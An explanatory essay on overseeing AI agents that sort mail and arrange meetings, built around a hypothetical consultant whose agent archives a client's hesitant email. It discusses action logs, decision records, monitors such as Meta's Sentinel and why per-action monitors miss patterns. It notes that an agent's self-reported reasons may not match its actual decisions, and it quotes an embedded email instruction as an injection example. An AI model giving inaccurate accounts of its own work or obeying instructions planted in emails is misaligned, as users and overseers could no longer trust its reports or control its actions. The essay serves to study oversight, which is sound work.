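# How people can oversee AI agents that handle their messages

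## What does an AI agent decide when it handles someone's messages?

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that answers questions and also takes actions with tools such as a mailbox, a calendar or a web browser. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT. The model reads and writes text, and the software around it turns some of what it writes into actions. For example, if the model writes a line proposing to archive an email, the software archives it. The agent's *principal* is the person it acts for. This is usually the user, the person who set the agent up, but it can also be an employer. A *correspondent* is anyone who writes to the user or receives a message from the user's agent.

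Software has sorted mail for decades. Spam filters remove junk, and mail programs let people write simple rules, such as one that moves everything from a certain address into a certain folder. The personal agents of late 2026 also read the whole message, judge what it is about and what the user would probably want, and act on that judgment. People who use such an agent will want to know which rules it applies, whether it follows the ones they gave it, and whether it favors some people over others without anyone having chosen that. These questions are hard to answer, partly because the agent decides so much.

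### How common such agents are

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026, and in the United Kingdom that November. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and it can read mail and, with permission, send it. By October 21, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had used it, and about a quarter of users were using it daily, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from a few weeks after the launch, when just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and over 4 million used it in any way. Zuckerberg named shopping as the most common use, ahead of email and calendars, so the number of people who have connected a mailbox is probably smaller still.

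OpenAI introduced its agents, called dots, in late September. At first only subscribers to its more expensive plans could have one. On December 2 the company opened them to its $20-a-month plan, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reported. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that ChatGPT as a whole has 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying. Those figures show how many people dots could reach, but give little indication of how many have one.

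Anthropic's Claude Duet is at an earlier stage. The company opened a preview on October 21 to paying US subscribers, who have to join a waitlist, and extended it to India in November. People Matters' *Anthropic brings Claude Duet AI agent app to India* lists consultants and small business owners among the intended users, who have to handle email, invoices, customers and meetings at once.

### Sending, filtering and scheduling

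People notice when an AI agent sends a reply, but by then the agent has already decided whether the message deserves one, how soon to answer, who gets a copy, and how warm or brisk to be. It has also decided what the reply discloses or promises, such as a price, a date, or the fact that the user is on holiday. Muse and Duet both ask before sending an email. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) reports that Duet drafts replies for the user to review and follows up on threads that have gone quiet. Even so, a user who edits a draft starts from an answer the agent chose, and she can't edit a reply that the agent never drafted.

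The provider sets some of the rules on sending. According to NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?*, Duet passes on health or financial information only when the user specifically tells it to, and a separate check blocks card numbers and government ID details. Employers can also be involved. In July 2026 Anthropic gave Claude the ability to draft, send and organize Microsoft 365 email and to manage calendar events, but an administrator has to enable this for the organization (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026). When an employee uses Claude this way, it may also be acting for her employer, whose wishes about outgoing mail could differ from hers.

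Filtering involves many more decisions and attracts less attention. For each incoming message, the agent chooses whether to *surface* it (bring it to the user's attention), archive it, or defer it. If it surfaces the message, it also chooses when to show it (now or in tomorrow's summary), where to rank it, and how much of its content to keep when summarizing. Duet sends a brief each morning, then contacts the user only when it judges that something needs their attention. Anthropic presents this judgment as the main reason to use the product, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. The company also concedes that the preview can misread a conversation or misjudge how urgent something is, NDTV Profit reports.

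When an agent handles a message depends partly on how often it checks for new ones. Duet checks the connected accounts every few hours because constant checking would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster, Anthropic explains in Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*. A message that arrives just after a check and needs an answer within the hour can therefore be handled too late, even if the agent would have ranked it first and no one decided that its sender should wait.

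Agents in workplace chat make a similar choice. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for team channels, reads all the messages in a channel to decide whether to join in unprompted, and it mostly stays out, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*. Staying out does little harm there because the people in the channel can read the message themselves, but when an agent archives a private email, quite possibly no person has read it.

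An agent can also err by bringing too much to the user's attention. Muse reminded one Meta employee to reply to a relative's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) recounts this as one of the staff concerns that Reuters reported, and adds that most of the issues seem to stem from a bug Meta has since fixed. Even if a bug caused it, such a reminder amounts to a judgment that the relative has waited long enough for a reply.

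Scheduling may be the job where the agent most often has to choose between people, even though it looks the most mechanical of the three, because a free hour can go to only one person. The agent decides which requests get a meeting, how long it lasts, which times to offer and to whom first, and whose meeting moves when two conflict. It may also decide whether the user's own time, such as lunch or the school run, counts as free. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, and iAfrica expects them to manage schedules over email threads, which would put the agent in direct contact with the people whose time it is arranging. The user can easily look at the resulting calendar, but it doesn't show which times the agent never offered or who would have preferred a different day.

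### An invented example: Dana

Dana is a hypothetical owner of a small consultancy, and the numbers in this example are invented but plausible. She regularly exchanges messages with 150 people: clients, former clients, suppliers, a few colleagues at other firms, and some friends. She receives 100 messages each working day. Her agent shows her 20 of them, drafts replies to 10 of those 20, and archives the other 80. It also arranges 12 meetings a week.

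| | Each working day | Each five-day week |
|---|---|---|
| Messages received | 100 | 500 |
| Surfaced | 20 | 100 |
| Surfaced with a draft reply | 10 | 50 |
| Archived | 80 | 400 |
| Meetings arranged | | 12 |

The agent decides 100 times a day whether to show or archive a message, and 20 times whether to draft a reply. That makes 600 decisions in a five-day week, not counting choices about wording, order, timing or the calendar. Most of them are easy, and Dana would have made the same ones herself, since a good part of the 80 will be newsletters, receipts and automatic notices. That is why she delegated the work. But a small number of the decisions matter, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest.

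### Stated rules and applied rules

Suppose Dana writes her agent an instruction to show her anything from a client that needs an answer this week. This is a *stated rule*, a written instruction about messages. Providers write stated rules too. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, Dots come with built-in rules about when to act and when to ask, and users can add their own.

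Two clients write to Dana on Monday. The first needs revised figures by Thursday. The second, who has worked with her for nine years, says there is no hurry, but he has been wondering whether the second phase of their project still makes sense and would love her thoughts. The agent shows Dana the first message and archives the second. Over the next three months, it passes on other clients' messages that contain a date or a direct demand, but few that are hesitant or very polite.

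The *applied rule* is the pattern the agent's decisions actually follow, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Here the rule is roughly to surface client messages that contain an explicit deadline. Every message in Dana's morning summary fits her instruction, because each comes from a client who needs an answer. The agent breached the instruction only in what it left out, including the nine-year client's message, which Dana would have called the most important of the week. The applied rule also shifts her attention from considerate clients to brusque ones, which she would never have asked for.

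With an old-fashioned mail filter, this gap hardly exists. The computer executes the line Dana writes, which contains an address and a folder, and if the filter misfires, she can read the line and see why. When a language model handles her mail, the outcome depends not only on her sentence but also on the model's training, the provider's instructions, what the agent has stored about her habits, and the wording of the message being handled. Her sentence also leaves questions open, such as what counts as needing an answer, or whether someone is a client if the last invoice went out two years ago. The agent has to settle these questions each time, and the way it tends to settle them becomes part of the applied rule.

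An agent can apply a rule that no one has stated. Dana may never have mentioned tone, but her agent may still draft longer and friendlier replies to people who write long and friendly messages. An applied rule is also usually a tendency, with exceptions. If the agent archives one email, many rules could explain it. The agent might archive long messages, messages from that sender, or messages that arrive on Mondays. People can begin to distinguish these rules only by looking at a series of decisions.

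The rule an agent applies can also change while the user's instructions stay the same. OpenAI announced on December 2 that dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, PYMNTS reported. Anthropic is still testing Duet's judgment about when to message people and will adjust it based on testers' feedback, according to Engadget. Both may well be improvements. But an agent could behave differently in December than it did in November under the same instructions, so a check the user made in November would be only a limited guide to its behavior in December.

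### Why delegation creates a monitoring problem

Principal-agent theory, the economic theory of delegation, long predates AI agents. Its standard cases are the shareholder and the manager, the patient and the doctor, and the insurer and the driver. In each, one person relies on another who can better see what is going on. Kenneth Arrow distinguished two forms of the problem this creates, *hidden action* and *hidden information*, and Dana faces both.

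Hidden action is anything the agent does that the principal does not observe. Dana sees 20 messages and a meeting on Thursday, but she does not see that the agent archived the other 80 messages and passed over an earlier slot for the meeting. The approvals that providers advertise cover only some of these actions. Duet waits for the user's consent before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything, but that list does not include archiving.

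Hidden information means that the agent has facts the principal lacks. Dana's agent has processed the text of all 100 messages, and she has read 20. Even a perfect list of the agent's actions would not solve this problem. If the list showed that the agent archived a client's message at 10:42, that action would no longer be hidden, but Dana still couldn't judge whether it was right, because that depends on what the client wrote. To find out, she would have to read the message, which is the work she was trying to avoid.

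Suppose Dana needs half a minute to read a message and judge whether it matters. Alone, she would spend 50 minutes a day on her 100 messages. With the agent she reads only 20, which takes 10 minutes and saves her 40. Reading the 80 archived messages to check the agent would use up all 40. If she reads a share *s* of them, she saves 40 × (1 − *s*) minutes, which is 20 if she reads half and 36 if she reads a tenth, but any wrongly archived message she skips stays archived. She still saves time when she checks the agent's drafts, because reading four sentences is faster than writing them, whereas reading an archived message to check the agent takes as long as sorting it herself.

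In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the cost of delegation into what the principal spends on watching the agent, what the agent spends on offering assurances, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones the principal would have made. Dana can reduce the remaining loss by watching more, but that takes time, so it would rarely make sense for her to eliminate it.

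Firms often get around the problem by paying for results. A salesman on commission needs less watching than one on a salary. This would not work as well for Dana. Her agent earns nothing she could withhold, and the results she cares about, such as whether a client is still with her next year, come late and depend on many other things. If the nine-year client leaves, the cause might be the archived message, the price, or a new finance director.

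The theory also tends to assume that the agent wants something for itself, typically more money or less effort. Dana's agent may have no motives of its own and still sort her mail by a rule she would reject, because her instruction was vague and its training made that rule more likely. But the company behind the agent does have interests. Meta plans to charge businesses fees on transactions that Muse facilitates, Asianet Newsable reports, so it stands to gain when users notice a shop's offer. That is a reason to check how an agent treats messages from shops, though it isn't evidence that Muse favors them.

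Dana can't rely on correspondents to point out that their messages have gone unanswered. Dana's client of nine years doesn't know that an agent archived his message. As far as he can tell, Dana has read it and not replied. He said there was no hurry, so he is unlikely to ask.

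## What can a user see of the agent's decisions today?

If Dana suspected that her agent was mishandling clients' mail, she would probably look first for a record of what it had done. How much she found would depend on the product. The table compares three personal agents, using information from autumn 2026.

| | Muse (November) | Dots (early December) | Claude Duet (October preview) |
|---|---|---|---|
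| Past actions | Full record | Finished tasks and recent results, in a view that OpenAI is now rolling out | Updates that Duet sends about its tasks |
| Planned actions | In the same record | Current tasks, and things the dot is watching | Suggested steps for urgent tasks |
| Permissions | List of every permission the user has approved | ChatGPT's app settings, plus any custom rules | User chooses which apps to connect |
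| Browser | User can watch and take over | User can open the dot's computer and watch | User can't watch or take over |
| Memory | User can read and edit it | Hidden at launch; user still can't delete single memories | Carried over from the user's Claude account |

### Actions, plans and permissions

Going by Meta's description, Muse has the fullest record. When Muse launched in September, Meta promised users an audit trail of everything the agent has done and plans to do. In November, Meta added that the record includes every permission the user has approved.

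It is less clear what counts as something Muse has done. Once a user connects her email, Muse reviews it and tells her about anything important. To do that, it has to judge which emails are unimportant, and Meta's description doesn't specify whether the record includes those judgments. Meta also runs a second agent, Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Sentinel might catch a reply that reveals too much. But if Muse reads a client's email and doesn't mention it to the user, Sentinel has nothing to check, because Muse hasn't sent anything.

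The list of permissions is useful because people misremember what they have allowed. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes a Muse user who had ticked "allow always" without realizing that this let the agent send his home address to everyone who made him an offer. The columnist Jason Aten found that Muse's Mac app could read his text messages, although he was sure he had refused. A Meta executive replied that users have to opt in to message syncing. Either way, Aten was wrong about what his agent could read. Users also grant some access without a separate decision, because Muse automatically connects to Facebook, Instagram and Threads if they sign up with a Meta account already linked to those services.

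OpenAI's dots launched on September 29 with a live view. Users could open a dot's cloud computer at any time and see what it was doing, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. This helps when a dot is filling in a form, but much less when it is handling mail, because the user would have to be watching at the moment the dot passed over a message, and people use dots so that they don't have to watch.

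In December OpenAI began to add a more lasting record. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* describes an activity view that lists what a dot is working on, what it is monitoring, and what it has finished. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus now includes Dots* explains that users open the view by tapping the dot's profile, and that they can also review recent results and delete assignments there. If "recent" means the last few weeks, the view would help Dana little, because the pattern in her clients' mail took three months to emerge.

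A dot's work and permissions can also be spread over several places. According to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, pausing a dot may not stop tasks the user scheduled separately or work the dot has passed to other OpenAI tools. Dots share app permissions with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, according to the trade site Search Engine Journal. Someone who connected her mailbox to ChatGPT last spring may therefore have given her dot access to it without thinking about it.

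Duet's users could see the least. When the preview opened in October, they could not watch the agent work in a browser or take over from it, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's Claude Duet AI agent can manage your work*. Anthropic may well lift these preview limits. Duet sends updates on its tasks during the day, but it writes them itself, so their accuracy depends on how well it reports its own work.

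Anthropic also offers a simpler arrangement, in which the user connects Claude to her Gmail account. *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Claude has been able to send and reply to emails from there since August. The mailbox then serves as a partial record, because the replies are kept in the sent folder. Hawkins mentions one person whose emails Claude signed off with "cheers", a word that person had never used. This small example of a preference nobody chose was easy to spot because the text was there to read. An archived email also stays in the mailbox, but Dana can't tell from it why it was archived.

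### What the agent remembers

An agent's memory consists of the notes it keeps about the user and the people she deals with. A single note can affect many decisions. If Dana's agent has noted that a client is patient, that note may determine how the agent handles his next ten emails, but a list of the agent's actions wouldn't show her the note's influence.

Muse's users can read and edit what it remembers, and they can tell it to forget a topic or a person. Google has introduced something similar for its assistant, Gemini, which can draw on the user's Gmail. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* reports that Gemini lists the main things it has learned, and the user can rewrite or delete any line. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* adds that the list covers the user's relationships, work and interests. Gemini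 also records each edit and when it was made, which would let a user check whether a change in the agent's behavior followed a change in its memory. However, the list summarizes only major details, so it could leave out a minor note about one supplier. Google officially offers the feature only to US subscribers on paid plans.

Dots are more closed. At launch, users could not view or edit individual memories, as Search Engine Journal found in OpenAI's help pages on September 30. In December, they still couldn't delete individual memories. Engadget reports that they can either ask the dot not to use certain information or delete the whole dot. Neither Engadget nor Tom's Guide mentions a new way to read the memories, so users probably still can't see them.

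A dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. This context is easier to inspect, and ChatGPT has its own controls for correcting what it has saved. What the dot learns while working is harder to inspect. For an agent that handles mail, this is probably the more important part, since it includes the dot's conclusions about the people who write.

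A dot can also add to these notes without being asked, which OpenAI calls proactive research. The dot reads the apps it has access to and saves private notes, but its research tools can't send messages, change anything in those apps, or control a browser. Search Engine Journal describes this mode as limited to reading and taking notes. The limit makes sense as a protection against unwanted emails, but it protects Dana less against neglected ones. If a dot reads her client's email overnight and notes that it needs no action, it may already have made the decision that matters to her, whether to act on the email, without changing anything in her mailbox.

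### What an action log leaves out

An *action log* is the record of what the agent did, such as messages sent, moved or deleted. Dana's log for the Monday when her client of nine years wrote might contain this line:

> 10:42. Archived 1 message from a client.

She can find the message and restore it. But the line doesn't include the reason for the decision, the model that made it, or the instructions in force at the time. It also doesn't show whether the agent considered putting the message in the next day's summary. And if the agent had left the message in the inbox and never brought it up, there might be no line, because there would have been no action to record.

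The alternatives an agent considered matter most when several people want the same thing. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests using a dot to spot a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and help rearrange the shifts. A log of that job would contain the new shifts, but a volunteer who has just been given the late shift for the third time would also want to know which other arrangements the dot tried and why it rejected them.

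The version of the model matters too. Engadget quotes Samir Ahmed, the head of the project, as saying that a dot chooses which models to use, so different models could handle two similar emails on the same day. Suppose Dana notices in December that her agent is archiving more polite messages than it did in November. Without knowing the version, she can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model, the dot picked a different one, or her clients became more polite before Christmas.

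A *decision record* would fill these gaps. It covers what the agent did, what it considered, which rule it used and what it chose not to do. Here is an invented example for the client's message.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message | Email from a client of nine years about the second phase of the project |
| Time | Monday, 10:42 |
| Decision | Archive; leave out of the next summary |
| Options rejected | Show it now; put it in the next summary; draft a reply |
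| Information used | Text of the email; Dana's instruction; a memory note, "relaxed about reply times" |
| Information available but not used | Earlier emails from the same client |
| Rule | Show Dana anything from a client that needs an answer this week |
| Reason | The sender is a client, but he wrote that there was no hurry |
| Certainty | Borderline |
| Versions | Model 3.2; provider's rules of September 14; Dana's rules of October 5; memory as of the previous Friday |
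| Follow-up | None |

This would show Dana why the agent made its mistake, while the action log would have shown only that something went wrong. The agent took "no hurry" literally, and an old note about the client's patience supported that reading. It never looked at the client's earlier emails, which might have shown how unusual it was for him to question the project. Dana could now correct the note, or tell the agent to show her any message in which a client seems to have doubts.

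Some of these entries deserve more trust than others. The software around the model can automatically record the time, the decision, the versions, and every email and memory note it gave the model to read, without relying on the model's description of itself. The reason is less reliable because it comes from the model, which can give a sensible reason that had little to do with its decision. How much Dana can trust the rejected options depends on how they were recorded. If the agent wrote a draft reply and then discarded it, the software can keep the draft, but if the model only says afterwards that it considered replying, Dana has no other evidence that it did.

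A record with only the automatic entries would still be useful. Dana could pull up every client email that the agent archived after reading a note about patience and see whether she agreed with the results, without having to trust the agent's explanation of its reasons.

Parts of such a record already exist. ChatGPT's Sources feature shows a user whether a past chat, a saved memory, an instruction, a file or a connected email helped to personalize an answer, and sometimes lets her correct the memory immediately. OpenAI warns that Sources may not include every factor. The feature is also attached to the chatbot's answers. An agent that archives an email produces no answer, so a similar feature for agents would have to attach the sources to the archived message.

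Another precedent is ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 for jobs such as booking appointments. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records that users could see a trace of all the agent's activity along with its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. They could also switch to a view of the agent's desktop, and for some sensitive tasks the agent required them to watch. So a company could show ordinary users a fairly detailed record well before the current products came out. But each record covered a single job the user had just requested, which is much easier to follow than hundreds of small decisions a week.

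### Visibility to other people

Much of the research on this subject concerns other people as well as the user. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It argues that regulators, companies and others affected by agents should have that information too, and assesses three ways of providing it.

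One is an *agent identifier*, which shows others that they are dealing with an agent and can also show which one. According to the AI Agent Index, ChatGPT Agent attaches a cryptographic signature to every request it sends to a website, so the site can check where the request came from. This doesn't help someone who gets an email from the agent. If OpenAI gives dots their own addresses, as it plans to, an address recognizable as a dot's could identify the agent to correspondents. Dana's client received no email, so an identifier on outgoing mail couldn't show him that an agent had read his message and put it away.

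Chan and colleagues also consider *real-time monitoring*, in which software watches an agent's activity and flags or stops problems as they happen. Meta's Sentinel is an example. Such monitoring works best when a single action is recognizably bad, such as sending a card number to a stranger. Archiving a polite email is a problem for Dana only as part of a pattern, so a monitor that judges each action separately would allow it every time.

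Their third measure, *activity logs*, is better suited to finding patterns, because someone can go back through the logs later. Chan and colleagues include records of an agent's inputs as well as its outputs. The inputs matter a lot here because a log of outputs might omit a message that the agent ignored, while a log of inputs would contain all 100 messages Dana received that day. The logs still wouldn't explain the agent's choices, but she could compare its inputs with its outputs.

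Companies' public documents are a poor substitute for such records. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a catalogue compiled by academic researchers, covers 30 agents and finds that most developers publish little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. ChatGPT Agent is one of the better-documented products and has a published report on its safety tests, but the only fairness test in its entry is BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal whether a model relies on social stereotypes. A good BBQ score offers general reassurance, but it gives little indication of whose emails an agent would archive and cannot show a user which emails it has already archived.

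### What fuller records would cost

Reading decision records could easily take longer than sorting the mail by hand. If each record is 150 words long, Dana's 100 messages a day produce 15,000 words. At 250 words a minute, she would need an hour to read them, and she could have sorted the mail herself in 50 minutes. A year of these records would take up only about 20 megabytes, so it makes sense to keep them all and read very few. Dana would open one when a client complained, or search for a particular group, such as borderline decisions about clients. She would need to be able to search the records by sender, rule and decision, which a chronological list wouldn't allow.

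The risk to other people's privacy is harder to deal with. Over 250 working days, Dana's agent would write 25,000 records, many of them about the 150 people she regularly exchanges messages with. Her mailbox already contains what those people wrote, but the records would add the agent's conclusions, for example that one client is wavering, that a supplier can safely wait, or that a friend writes too often. Anyone who got hold of the file could see whom the agent puts first and whom it ignores. Dana's correspondents didn't agree to her use of an agent, and most of them don't know it exists.

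The notes that agents already keep raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Tom's Guide advises particular caution about giving a dot access to information about family members, colleagues or anyone who has shared something in confidence, and points out that telling the dot to respect privacy doesn't restrict what it can read. Meta says it doesn't link information about people who don't use Muse to any Meta account, and that it stores the information so that the company can't reasonably identify them. That gives them some protection against Meta, but less against Dana or someone who breaks into her account, because an agent can't be of much use with her mail unless it knows which client is which.

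Encryption could help in a similar way. In September Meta announced a version of Muse, due later in the year, that would encrypt all of a person's data with a key only that person holds, so that even Meta could not read it. A detailed decision record would then add much less to what the provider knows. The correspondents would still have to trust Dana with the record.

Deleting old records protects correspondents more directly, but it also destroys evidence. This conflict is extreme with dots, because disconnecting an app doesn't erase what the dot has kept from it, and the user has to reset or delete the dot to clear that information. According to Search Engine Journal, a reset also deletes the dot's conversations and scheduled tasks. If Dana reset her dot to protect a client's confidence, she would lose much of what she needed to find out how it had been treating him.

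A better design would let Dana delete one person's details and keep the rest. It could also store a link to each email instead of a copy, so that deleting the email would remove its text from the record too. The provider could then remove the agent's remarks about people after a fixed period and keep only the decision, the rule and the versions. The right period is hard to choose. Thirty days would protect Dana's correspondents fairly well and be long enough to investigate a single lost message. But her agent's tendency to pass over hesitant clients took three months to become visible, and by then its remarks about the first of them would have been gone for two months.

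## Can the agent's rules be written down and read?

A decision record would include the rule behind each decision, which assumes that someone can put that rule into words. This was easy with the first programs that sorted mail by content, because users wrote the rules themselves.

### From written rules to learned ones

Thomas Malone and colleagues at MIT described one such program, the Information Lens, in *Intelligent Information-Sharing Systems* (1987). Senders picked a template, such as a meeting announcement or a request for action, and filled in fields like the date and the deadline. Recipients wrote if-then rules about those fields. One rule might label everything from two named managers "VIP", and another might move any VIP's request for action to an urgent folder. To find out why a message was in a folder, a user could call up the rules that had applied to it.

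Such rules are easy to read but tedious to maintain. Abnormal AI's *Beyond a Rules Engine* gives the example of a company that wants to keep rival firms' recruiters out of its employees' mail. An administrator writes a rule that catches outside emails containing words like "opportunity" and "recruiter". It misses emails in Japanese, so he adds Japanese phrases. It also blocks an agency the company has hired, so he adds an exception. In the summer, the rule sends students' questions about internships to spam. Abnormal AI sells an alternative to such rules, so it had reason to pick an awkward case. Still, the administrator could find the cause of each mistake by reading the rule.

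Pattie Maes, also at MIT, thought written rules were too much work for people, who had to notice that a rule would help, write it, and keep it up to date. In *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), she described a mail agent that learned by watching its user. It stored the features of each message, such as the sender and the words in the subject line, along with what the user did with it. When a new message arrived, the agent found the most similar old ones and predicted that the user would do the same. The user set two confidence thresholds. The agent acted by itself when its confidence was above the higher one, and made a suggestion and waited when it was between the two. The user had no rule to read, but the agent could show her the old messages behind a prediction, and she could judge whether the comparison made sense because she had handled those messages herself.

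Gmail's Priority Inbox brought learned sorting to a much larger public in 2010. Douglas Aberdeen and colleagues at Google explained its workings in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (2010). The program estimated the probability that a user would act on a message, for example by opening or answering it, soon after it arrived. It used hundreds of features, including how often she read that sender's mail and whether she had started the thread. Each feature had one weight learned from all users and another learned from her alone. The program multiplied the features by their weights, added up the results to get a score *s*, and converted the score into a probability:

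*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a score of 2 gives about 88 percent. If the probability passed a threshold, Gmail marked the message as important. The user could see the mark and correct it, but she couldn't see the weights, and a list of several hundred numbers wouldn't have helped her much. The program also learned from what she did, which could differ from what she would have wanted. If she kept putting off her aunt's emails, she would have trained it to treat them as unimportant.

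With language-model agents, users are writing rules again, but in ordinary sentences. ChatGPT can now run a task whenever an email arrives, and a reporter tried this for TechRadar's *'I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went'*. Users can limit the trigger to certain senders or subjects, much as they could in 1987. The reporter let any email trigger the task and asked ChatGPT to flag anything that required action or came from family. The first alert came about two hours later, for a message from the bank that turned out to need no reply. The instruction contained no error, but ChatGPT had to decide what "required action" meant, and the reporter couldn't look up how it did so.

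### The layers of an agent's rules

The table shows the main sources of an agent's behavior, roughly in order of authority.

| Layer | Who writes it | Can the user read it? | What happens in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published principles | Provider | Yes, though some detail may be missing | The firmest ones override everything else |
| System prompt | Provider, or the company that built the app | Often not | Overrides the user |
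| Custom rules and instructions | User | Yes | Override the defaults; a later instruction usually beats an earlier one |
| Stored memory | Mostly the agent | Depends on the product | Can change defaults without anyone asking for it |
| Trained habits | Nobody writes them as rules | No | Should yield to all the others, but sometimes don't |

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long document about how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version gives every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). *Root* rules are fixed, and nobody can override them. *System* rules also come from OpenAI but can vary with the product or the user's age. Instructions from developers, the companies that build apps on the model, rank next, followed by instructions from users. *Guidelines* rank lowest and are defaults that the model can drop because of context alone. Text inside an email or a web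 page has no authority. If a correspondent writes "forward this to all your contacts", the agent should treat the sentence as information about the email, not as an order.

OpenAI rewrote the Spec on October 29, 2026, organizing it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions in his newsletter thezvi, found the order of authority essentially unchanged. But in a change relevant to mail, the principle that the model should control and report the side effects of its actions moved from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly relax it.

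The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies less on ranked rules. It contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly describes the character and judgment Anthropic hopes Claude will have. It also covers how Claude should treat people who are not its principals. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing their interests. People who write to Dana might welcome this, but she could learn little from it about which of two polite emails her agent would show her.

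The *system prompt* is text that the provider or the app's developer places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it. Suppose the system prompt in Dana's mail app limits morning summaries to ten items. Dana tells the agent to include every client's message, and one morning there are 14. Under OpenAI's ranking, the limit overrides her instruction, and she can't know why four clients are missing unless the agent mentions it. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 Spec that users may be unaware of such messages. It also promises to be open when it uses them to significantly change how its own products behave. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude chat apps since 2024, but other companies can build on Claude with their own prompts. Under the constitution, Claude may keep such a prompt confidential but shouldn't deny that it exists, so Dana could at least find out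 that there is one.

Users have most control over the instructions they write themselves. OpenAI's dots have a Custom Rules setting for these, which can make a dot freer or more cautious. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* notes that these rules can't lift the limits on what a dot does while researching unprompted. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts. A separate check can still work when the model has misread its instructions.

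Tom's Guide offers sample rules that people can give their dots. Its email rule lets the dot prepare drafts but requires the user to approve each message's exact wording and recipients. This is clear enough that a user could tell when the dot had broken it. Its notification rule is riskier. The dot should interrupt only for a timely decision, an approaching deadline, or something that meets an agreed threshold, and put routine news in a daily summary. That works for price alerts, but if Dana gave this rule to her mail agent, she would be putting into words much the same rule that made it overlook her client of nine years, who had said there was no deadline.

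Memory is harder to classify. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail. So although a client's email has no authority to instruct the model, it can contribute to a memory that changes how the model treats him. In the 2026 Spec, OpenAI tries to keep such influences visible. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user comparing job offers with the model's help. The model may consider that she once said she wanted predictable hours, provided it shows her this assumption and lets her correct it. Like ChatGPT's Sources feature, this helps only when the model writes an answer, which it doesn't do when it archives an email.

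The model's trained habits are not written down anywhere, so even the provider has to discover them by testing. When OpenAI measured how well its models complied with the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Newer models are probably better, but according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said in October that its current models still don't fully reflect the updated Spec. A user can read the Spec to learn what OpenAI is aiming for, which helps her argue that an agent has behaved wrongly, but she can't use it to predict a particular decision about her mail.

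### Three messages that an instruction doesn't settle

Suppose Dana writes to her agent, "Answer clients quickly and keep newsletters away from me." She can read this instruction whenever she likes, and it would be enough to decide how to handle most of her mail. But one Friday, she gets three messages for which it isn't enough.

One is a client's monthly newsletter. In its fourth item, the client announces that the head of operations, who hired Dana, is leaving at the end of the month. The email is both from a client and a newsletter, so both halves of Dana's instruction apply, and they conflict. An old mail filter would have applied whichever rule came first in the list, and Dana could have checked the order. Her agent might archive the newsletter, show it to her, or pull out the fourth item and discard the rest. Pulling out the item would be best, but she didn't ask for that in her instruction.

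At six in the evening, another client disputes an invoice and demands $2,000 back. A quick answer would be to apologize and promise to put things right, which might later look like an admission. Dana's agent also has to decide whether "answer clients quickly" allows it to send a reply or only to draft one. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a similar case from OpenAI's new Spec. A user has allowed the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change, the model should stop and check, because the user gave that permission with ordinary invoices in mind. By the same reasoning, "answer clients quickly" shouldn't cover giving money away. Dana might not find out whether her agent reasons the same way until a client disputes an invoice.

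The third message comes from a man who was a client until two years ago and has since become more of a friend. He writes at length about his divorce and asks whether Dana would like to have lunch sometime. If the agent counts him as a client, it will quickly draft a brisk reply. If it doesn't, it may infer that he can wait, because her instruction mentions only clients. Dana would want to see this email that evening and answer it in her own words, but neither reading of her instruction would lead the agent to handle it that way.

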